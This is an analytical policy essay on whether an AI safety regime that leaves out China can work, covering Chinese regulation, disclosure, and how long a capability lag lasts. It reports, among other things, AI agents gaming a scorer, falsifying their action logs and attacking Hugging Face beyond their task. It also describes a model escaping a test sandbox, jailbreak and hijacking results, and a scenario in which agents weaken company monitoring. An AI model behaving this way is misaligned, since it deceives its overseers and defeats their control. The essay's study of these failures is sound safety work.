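The clearest example so far of a dangerous failure inside a leading laboratory happened at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs it from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

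OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, some based on an unreleased internal model. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next few days.

Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they began looking for ways to get the automatic scoring system to pass them anyway. Some assigned work to others, and some ran experiments that risked their own scores but gave the group useful information. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which was not part of their task. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, and attacked the company mainly to learn how the scoring system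 worked.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. These falsifications were all small, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, but investigators rely on the same records.

METR's investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR concluded that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the findings except where noted in the report.

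The incident did not require anyone outside OpenAI to obtain a model, remove its safeguards or intend harm. A regime could have addressed several of the causes directly by requiring stronger isolation of test systems, inspecting the tests or making the company monitor them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs and tests in which models used tools. The company paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards at a smaller scale.

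There have been other such failures. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to Parrack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. These cases do not show that American laboratories are more careless than Chinese ones, because the public usually learns about such incidents only if a company discloses them or an investigator gets access. Chinese companies may have had incidents that nobody outside has heard about.

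The damage in July was small, but people disagree about how much further a similar failure could go. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into the operation and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed them more of its work, they could come to control how it built future systems. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those systems.

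Cotra's intuition is that the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover, though nobody can measure this. In her scenario, the agents would have to pursue an aim for much longer than they did in July and hide it from people who are now looking for it. But almost every step happens inside one leading company. If that company is in a member state, the regime has several chances to stop the process before it endangers everyone.

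### The laboratory that arrives later

A Chinese laboratory will reach the same level of ability some months later, perhaps with less alignment work. If its system escaped, the regime's members would be in danger too, as Ryan points out. On this objection, the regime covers only the first system to reach that level.

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht notes that if even one major American developer abandoned an agreement to slow down, almost as much risk would remain as without the agreement. An American company that did this would be building the newest systems. Loss of control seems less of a weakest-link problem when the company outside the agreement is Chinese, because it would be reaching a level that others had already studied for some months.

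The follower's chip shortage strengthens the objection. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. A laboratory with a third of the chips would find that compute harder to spare, especially if it were trying to catch up.

A laboratory that trails the leaders can use what they have learned about keeping their systems under control. Suppose the first laboratory to reach a new level of capability has a 4% chance of losing control without the regime's rules and a 1% chance with them, and a Chinese laboratory that arrives later has a 4% chance either way. The chance that at least one of them loses control is about 7.8% without the regime and 5.0% with it. If the Chinese laboratory adopts the members' methods and lowers its own chance to 1%, that combined chance falls to 2.0%. In this invented example, sharing the methods reduces the risk by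 about as much as the rules did.

A follower has good reason to accept such help, because a company gains nothing from a system that ignores its instructions. An attacker, by contrast, wants to remove a safeguard against misuse because it stops them doing what they intend. Members would not need to force Chinese laboratories to adopt better control methods if those methods worked and were affordable.

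Researchers from both countries already agree on much of this in principle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. It says sharing much of this research would serve every party "at little to no competitive cost". Leicht's co-author, Singer, thinks Beijing may become more open to slowing down once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

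Sharing safety methods only helps if members have developed them by the time the follower needs them. The Singapore Consensus lists as unsolved problems how to test a model that can tell it is being tested and how to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. If solving these problems takes five years, a lead of a few months will give the follower a useful warning but no solution. Publishing a method also doesn't let members check whether a laboratory in Hangzhou is using it.

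Beijing may be most willing to cooperate on misuse, the risk that members of a partial regime are least able to contain without its help. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes broad agreement that governments must keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, but calls loss of control the most debated of the shared concerns. In May, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

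### Four hard cases

A terrorist who runs an open-weight model on their own machines is the simplest case of misuse and the hardest for a regime without China to prevent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the danger still comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because the largest open models are expensive to run. However, smaller models are steadily lowering that cost.

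Members can still obstruct the attack at other stages. The Singapore Consensus recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works whichever model the attacker used, but an attacker could order from a country that doesn't screen. It also recommends removing dangerous material from training data, currently the safeguard that is hardest to undo after release. Only the developer can filter the training data, so members would depend on Chinese firms choosing to, as Moonshot did with hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

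Theft of a frontier model resembles misuse in its effects. The thief gets the members' newest abilities without their monitoring, and defenders lose the time that the lag gave them. But the regime has much more influence over theft, because it happens at a member's laboratory, where the regime can require better security. Leaving China out makes that security more expensive, because it has to stop Chinese intelligence services. Anthropic recommends protecting the most capable models against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, and says that laboratories inside one would not have to treat each other as threats.

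A government's use of AI against another state is also misuse, but the argument about the least guarded model does not help much here, because a state can build its own model without safeguards and keep it secret. In his July statement, Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's armed forces and security services. Such a government would want the best model and as many copies as possible because its opponent would also be using AI, so being first matters much more to it than to a terrorist.

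Members' rules on testing and release would do almost nothing to stop such an attack. Their advantage in chips might help, and Parrack argues that the United States could run several AI defenders for each Chinese attacker. That is more reassuring for cyberattacks than for biological ones, but even a cyberattacker needs to find only one weak hospital or power station. A regime that reduced accidents could still leave its members worse off in this case if it made them lose their lead, which is the danger Johnson and Bessent stress.

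In the last case, AI systems at a Chinese laboratory begin to improve their successors with little human help. This is a loss-of-control risk, but it also casts doubt on the claim that the newest abilities will stay inside the regime. If progress became fast enough, the laboratory could overtake regime members that had slowed down, and the most dangerous systems would then be in a country the regime does not cover.

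The follower's shortage of chips makes that less likely. By Parrack's estimate of relative research speeds, a leading American laboratory could slow to just over half speed without falling behind, provided its Chinese counterpart did not steal its models or discover a much better method. The American laboratory would have little room to stop completely. Anthropic's policy reflects this limit. The company promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

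A follower could also lose control of a self-improving system without overtaking anyone. Members could then respond with stronger systems of their own if they had kept those under control, which is another reason for them to be careful. But they would have had no right to inspect the follower's laboratory, and might learn of the accident only after the system had escaped.

| Question | Misuse | Loss of control |
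|---|---|---|
| What level of ability is dangerous? | A level that depends on the task, and rises if defences improve | Any level that the developer can't reliably oversee |
| Who can trigger the harm? | Anyone who can get and run a capable model | The few laboratories with the newest systems, then their followers |
| Does being first matter? | Little for terrorists, a lot for states | A lot |
| Does the harm stay in one country? | Not reliably | Not reliably |
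| Can defences catch up? | Often in software, slowly in biology | Only if oversight improves as fast as ability |
| What can a regime without China do? | Gain time, and protect abilities that outside models lack | Reduce much of the early risk, but less of the risk from followers |

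## How careful Chinese laboratories and regulators are

A regime without China would leave Chinese laboratories to Chinese law and their own judgement. Premise 4 is that they would be less careful than laboratories that follow the regime's rules. That is almost certainly true to some degree, because a serious regime would require more care than any laboratory takes now. The size of the difference matters more, and it varies from one danger to another.

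### What Chinese law checks

A company needs official clearance before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. American law has no such requirement for chatbots offered in the United States. China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC) and six other agencies brought the rule into force in August 2023 through the Interim Measures for generative AI services. Any provider whose service could sway public opinion must assess the service's security and register its algorithm. Officials also test the model by asking it questions, and they can delay the launch. Hundreds of services have gone through this process.

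TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the requirements for the assessment in February 2024, and they became the basis of a national standard in November 2025. A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It tests the model on 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to decline. The 31 risks start with incitement to subvert the state and include obscenity, discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. The assessment does not measure how much the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid.

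The Measures also exempt anyone who builds or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exemption covers the kind of internal use where loss-of-control risk begins. A laboratory could train a system far stronger than anything on sale and use thousands of copies for its own research without registering it.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it when discussing political stability as well as accidents. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns people hoping for common ground that the Communist Party's political goals remain central, and that parts of the official idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

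The procedure is still of some use against catastrophic risk. Chinese firms already employ people to filter training data, write test questions and get models past an examiner before launch. If Beijing decided to check models for help with biological weapons, it could add questions on the subject to a test that every major public chatbot already has to pass.

After issuing its rules on generative AI, CAC held back from new binding legislation and kept its influence through guidance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, include state support for AI research and better monitoring of AI risks, but no new duties for developers. Beijing has been readier to legislate on social harms. For example, it has banned AI partners for minors, according to *China bans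 AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

### Official guidance on loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has updated every year since 2024, is the main official text on the dangers that the law leaves out. TC260 published the third version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

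The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in 2025, added preventing loss of control to its principles. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap". The second version also sorted risks into five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

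The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is beginning to speed up its own development through self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its pace and direction exceed what they can foresee and control. This version adds a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. It also describes promoting innovation as the first priority, so it is not a plan to slow AI development.

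The framework does not bind companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is guidance, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise firms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the second version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

Some of those standards are now planned. In a report on AI agents, TC260 proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Concordia AI found that the report dealt mostly with everyday failures such as data leaks, but also covered limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

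Official concern about loss of control seems to be growing from a low level. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. In July 2026, Xi used the phrase "loss of control" about AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists, describes this as his first known mention of the risk specifically for AI, but says it is unclear whether he meant misaligned systems.

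### Promises by companies and institutes

Seventeen Chinese firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed AI safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance. They promised to have people attack their models to find faults, to protect their data and infrastructure, and to research frontier risks, but they face no penalty for breaking these promises. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" with American developers, though China Media Project quotes him sceptically.

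A laboratory may sign a safety commitment and not keep it. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu joined Western companies in promising to publish a safety framework, with thresholds for unacceptable risk, by the next summit in February 2025. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, still could not find one from Zhipu.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese counterpart to the Western companies' frameworks. It covers seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and uncontrolled automated research. For each danger, a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks intolerable risk. A developer should strengthen its protections and control deployment if its model crosses a yellow line, and suspend development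 or deployment if it crosses a red line.

The laboratory tested recent frontier models against these lines in 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line, although some had crossed a yellow one. Those results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The framework's larger weakness is that the firms building China's strongest models are not required to use it.

China launched its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025, as another study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes. CnAISDA is a network of existing universities and institutes that represents China in international discussions. That July, it hosted the Shanghai conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The British institute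 cannot either, but it tests leading American models through agreements with their developers.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | August 2023 | Binding on services offered to the public in mainland China |
| TC260's security requirements | February 2024, national standard from November 2025 | Formally a recommendation, but companies need to meet it to get clearance |
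| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, 2025 and September 2026 | None, though regulators can use it as a yardstick |
| AI safety commitments by 17 firms | December 2024 | None |
| CnAISDA | February 2025 | No regulatory powers |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's risk framework | July 2025 | None |

### What the laboratories disclose

The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in its winter 2025 index. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai, DeepSeek and the American firms xAI and Meta got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. The institute found no public safety framework for only the three Chinese companies (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025). The best American laboratories were therefore clearly ahead of the Chinese ones, but the weakest were about level with them.

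Tests for dangerous abilities show a similar difference. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what each firm has published. One developer's biology tests included mistakes from real laboratory work and an outside evaluation by SecureBio, an American biosecurity group. Chinese firms have mostly published scores for useful skills such as programming.

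That has started to change. CAISI noted that when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Two months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That autumn, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from cheating on their training tasks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

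Chinese researchers are also publishing more on frontier safety. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). However, most of the research groups are at universities, and their papers do not show that companies have adopted the methods.

Chinese institutions test models independently of their developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces a Concordia AI platform that tracks models from 15 developers worldwide for risks of hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it tracked, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The state-affiliated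 think tank that gave loss of control a low priority tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

The clearest case of a Chinese laboratory giving up some ability for safety came in October 2026. As Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model kept getting better at breaking into software, although the company had not set out to teach it that. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

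Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each test problem involved a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing on the target.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
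| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills reduced its gain over its predecessor by about a sixth, from 57 points to 47.5. The cuts did little to limit what an attacker can get, because DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro could probably also restore much of the missing skill by training it on security exercises.

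*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company reasons that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limit is relative to the leading models, so it loosens whenever a leading laboratory releases a stronger one. If the members of a regime held back their most dangerous hacking models, Moonshot's principle would require it to hold back too. A regime could therefore influence at least one Chinese laboratory without Beijing's signature, although Moonshot could drop the principle if following it became expensive.

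### How readily Chinese models comply with harmful requests

American government tests have found Chinese models much easier to misuse than American ones. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and several American models with openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak (wording that gets a model to ignore its training to refuse). DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

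CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on American models. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI tested it in July 2026. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It resisted new attacks, generated by an automated system, for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models. It also refused most of 30 requests for help with plainly criminal hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

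However, those refusals depended on wording. CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building a working attack but had no openly criminal purpose, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking either. British participation in that test makes it harder to dismiss the result as American self-interest.

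CAISI's tests probably exaggerate the difference in how careful the companies are. In the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI queried American models as the public gets them, with their classifiers switched on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers without adding safeguards. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The comparison is a fair test of what an attacker can get, because attackers can download the weights too, but a less fair test of how careful Z.ai is, because Z.ai may well filter its own service.

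Testing with public jailbreaks also favours the companies that have had the best chance to study and block them. CAISI's biology test scored whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so a model that gave a would-be poisoner detailed but wrong instructions would look dangerous. These objections cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the overall finding, which agrees with the Chinese think tank's tests of coding models.

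### Members' laboratories fall short too

Comparing the worst Chinese practice with the best American policy documents would be misleading. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found that Anthropic's safety policy lacked complete models of how each harm might come about. The institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that Google DeepMind was still working out what to do if a model reached the higher of its two warning levels for misalignment.

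American companies are also becoming less open. Fudan University, summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that major developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40.

Strong safeguards can also fail. In June, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that bypassed the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable and exposed the hacking ability of the underlying Mythos model, as Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports. The discovery led Washington to impose its temporary export controls on both models.

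In August 2026 it emerged that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier for a similar reason, on a far larger scale. Chinese and American laboratories cannot yet rely on their agents to stay inside a test environment.

The US government is no keener on restraint than China's. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" and wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". But American companies face some rules that Chinese ones do not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The European Union imposes comparable duties on companies that sell there.

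On present evidence, the leading American laboratories are more careful than the leading Chinese ones. The difference is clear in biology and in what they disclose, but much smaller in keeping control of agents, which every laboratory is struggling to do.

### Where Chinese practice could stand in for membership

If China is outside the regime, its own safeguards could best make up for its absence in preventing terrorists from using models to make biological weapons. Beijing fears such attacks as much as other governments do, and CAC already examines chatbots before launch. Adding dangerous biology to that examination would require a political decision but no new institution. To be of much use abroad, the examination would have to cover published weights as well as public services, and the law currently doesn't require testing either for dangerous biology.

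Members could expect Chinese laboratories to show only partial restraint on hacking, and that restraint could change. Z.ai delayed a release by two weeks and Moonshot reduced one capability, but each decided for itself how much caution was enough. One laboratory's caution also helps little if a rival publishes something equally dangerous.

Loss of control is the hardest case because Chinese law does not cover the internal work where the danger starts, and the framework that mentions loss of control is voluntary. The firms' own interest in obedient systems gives some protection, but it did not prevent the failures at OpenAI, which had the same interest and more money to spend on monitoring. Domestic practice would give no protection against the Chinese government's own use of AI, because CAC does not supervise the army.

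Stricter Chinese rules would also work only as well as Beijing enforced them. CAC tends to enforce its technology rules unevenly and in campaigns. During China's drive against air pollution after 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Local governments would have similar reasons to overlook violations by their leading AI companies.

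Members of the regime could test whether each new open-weight model refuses harmful requests, but they would have to inspect a laboratory in Beijing to see how it supervises its AI agents. China already admits international inspectors to some of its civil nuclear sites.

A smaller step would be for each side to accept the other's tests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, raised this idea in March 2026 at the first meeting of a Chinese standards group he chairs. The group's vice-chairs come from state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the idea has reached people inside the Chinese system.

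Even modest improvements in Chinese practice would be worth having. In the earlier invented example, the regime cut total risk to 4.0% a year, half of it from outside the regime. If better Chinese practice reduced that outside risk from 2% to 1%, the total would fall to about 3.0%, the same gain as halving the members' remaining risk.

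## How much outside capability a regime could tolerate

Members of a regime can't rely on Chinese laboratories becoming more careful. They also need to decide how capable a Chinese model can become before the regime has failed.

A regime could hold outside models to an absolute or a relative standard. An absolute standard requires that no outside model pass a stated danger level, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A relative standard lets outside models reach any level, as long as they trail the members' models by at least the time defenders need to prepare. The claim that a regime without China is futile is strongest under the absolute standard, because laboratories that trail by three to eight months will soon pass any level the leaders have passed. Under the relative standard, a lag of a few months may be enough for some dangers.

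### Why a fixed limit gets harder to hold

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy, argues that trying to keep a particular ability out of circulation indefinitely is a mistake. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which concern the largest and most expensive systems that only a few firms can build, from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Fixed-capability policies have to cover more developers every year, because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly once someone has it.

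She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs still need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that this physical bottleneck makes nuclear controls somewhat enforceable, though they still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

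Toner's argument counts against a permanent absolute standard even in a regime that included China. Chinese membership would bind the strongest outside laboratories, which might keep a limit in place for years longer. Eventually, though, the limit would have to cover universities, small companies and people with powerful home computers.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes that defenders use the limited time before a dangerous AI ability spreads to prepare for it. She calls this period, when they know what attackers will soon be able to do, the adaptation buffer.

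*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* had already argued that the biggest spenders tend to discover a dangerous ability first and that smaller developers reach it later.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes three ways defenders can respond once a capability has spread: avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes a dangerous use harder, as when a company refuses to synthesise a pathogen's DNA. Defence blocks or limits the first harm, as a software fix does. Remedy reduces the damage that follows, for example by restoring a hospital's records from a backup.

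Defenders can lose part of the buffer if nobody tells them it has started. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) measures the useful time from when a laboratory discloses an ability to governments, and reports that no mechanism existed for tracking the abilities of companies' internal models. California has since begun to require reports on the risks of internal use. But Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and GLM-5.3 could build similar cyberattacks about five months after the announcement. Most defenders therefore lost about a fifth of the time they might have had.

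How long a buffer needs to be depends on the defence, as some real cases show.

| Defence | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a web browser | Mozilla now ships Firefox updates every week | Days to weeks, including installation |
| Updating hospital and company computers | Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but in May the attack still disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts | More than two months |
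| Screening DNA orders | The US government ordered screening rules in October 2023, and they took effect for federally funded buyers in April 2025 | 18 months, for part of one country's market |
| Developing and distributing a vaccine | Scientists published the Covid-19 genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December | 11 months, and almost two years to give half the world's people a first dose |

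The present lag is long enough for browser updates but not for a vaccine. It is also too short for the DNA rules if work on them starts only when a leading model gains the relevant ability. Much of the delay over the DNA rules was administrative, and a worried government could move faster, but it could also lose interest. Nine days after the rules took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise them.

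Defenders can start sooner if researchers foresee an ability, so Toner recommends better forecasting as well as modest delays in releasing models. Companies can run trials that compare how well people plan a dangerous task with and without a model's help, which may give warning before the help becomes substantial. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. Governments could have begun work then on screening, stockpiles of protective equipment and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, because these don't depend on knowing which model an attacker will use.

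Several dangerous abilities might also arrive at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between deployments of important new abilities with the time society needs to assess and respond to each one. If a new danger appeared every three months and each defence took nine months, defenders would always be working on three. They would not necessarily be losing, because existing safeguards may already cover some new abilities and others may be minor. But a regime that checked each danger separately could conclude that every buffer was long enough while the few agencies handling all of them ran out of staff.

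### How quickly a slowdown uses up the lag

Members would also want to slow down to make their own systems safer, which would shrink the lag between them and outsiders. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how quickly.

Suppose leaders and followers now advance at the same speed, with the followers seven months behind. If the leaders then join a regime that halves their speed and the followers don't slow down, the followers gain half a month of progress every month and close the gap in 14 months.

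Chinese laboratories would probably slow down if the leaders did, because some of their progress comes from what the leaders publish, sell or leak. If half of it does, halving the leaders' speed would slow the Chinese laboratories by a quarter. They would then gain a quarter of a month on the leaders every month, and would take 28 months to close a seven-month gap.

If followers trail members by L months, members run at a fraction m of full speed, and a share d of followers' progress depends on members' progress, followers catch up after L / ((1 − m)(1 − d)) months.

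The relative standard fails once followers need less time to reach the leaders' current level than defenders need to prepare, which happens before the gap closes. The table shows when followers would come within three months of the leaders' current level and when they would catch up completely, if members run at half speed throughout.

| Lag at the start | Followers at full speed: within three months | Followers at full speed: gap closes | Followers at three-quarters speed: within three months | Followers at three-quarters speed: gap closes |
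|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 8 months | 7 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 8 months | 14 months | 19 months | 28 months |
| 14 months | 22 months | 28 months | 47 months | 56 months |

The table's shortest and longest lags are the extremes Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025. A regime would probably need much tighter controls to restore a 14-month lag. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years.

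If the followers were seven months behind, a defence that takes a year would not be ready in time, even if they slowed to three-quarters speed. If they were 14 months behind, members could run at half speed for four months before the followers came within a year of them, or for 20 months if the followers also slowed to three-quarters speed.

The total delay that members can accept without losing their lead does not depend on how sharply they slow down. Stopping completely for seven months and running at half speed for 14 both put them seven months behind where they would have been, which is enough for an independent follower seven months back to catch up. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead assumes this kind of follower. If half of the followers' progress depends on the members, the acceptable delay doubles to 14 months, which is within the extra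 year or two that Amodei wants.

Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on the American leaders, but two estimates suggest a share of about half. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the raw American lead at four to eight months in August 2026 and estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In the simple model, these figures imply that between a third and two-thirds of Chinese progress depends on the leaders. Parrack's figure of 1.9 for the American advantage in research speed implies that a Chinese laboratory working alone would advance at about 53% of the leaders' speed. If Chinese laboratories are keeping pace, the other 47% presumably comes mostly from the leaders. Both estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how research speeds up with more compute, and the share would fall if Chinese laboratories learned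 to do without American models.

The same arithmetic roughly shows which proposals fit within the present lag. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to five months. Members could accept these delays without losing their lead even if China did not slow down at all, though the longer one would use up most of a seven-month lag.

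In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a more severe measure, a cap on the share of its compute that a company may spend on making models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. A seven-month lag would not allow a delay that long if Chinese laboratories progressed independently, but it would if they depended on the leaders for half of their progress. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up something more durable.

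In the simple model, a regime that wants to reduce both misuse and loss of control cannot use the same months of its lead for both. Each month that members use for safety research, without slowing the followers equally, shortens the warning that defenders get of the next dangerous ability. The slowdown also makes that ability arrive later, which gives defenders more time to prepare if someone has forecast it. If nobody has, they may be worse off than without the slowdown.

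The model also treats monthly progress as constant. If AI systems greatly speed up research, a follower that reached the same stage could cover a seven-month gap faster than the table shows, or the leaders could pull away just as abruptly.

### When members would have to speed up

A regime that tolerates outside progress needs a way to loosen its own rules before the lag becomes too short. Finke is one of the few researchers to have worked out how much notice states should give before leaving an AI agreement. His scenario is easier than this one because he assumes that the NATO countries and China have both signed, and that only much weaker states remain outside. His hypothetical agreement caps the compute in any one training run.

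Finke bases his four-month notice period on a scenario in which one of these states becomes a threat. A country that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The data centre could be ready in as little as four months, and the signatories need to be free of the cap by then. Four months is short notice for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements he compares it with. The Paris climate agreement requires a year.

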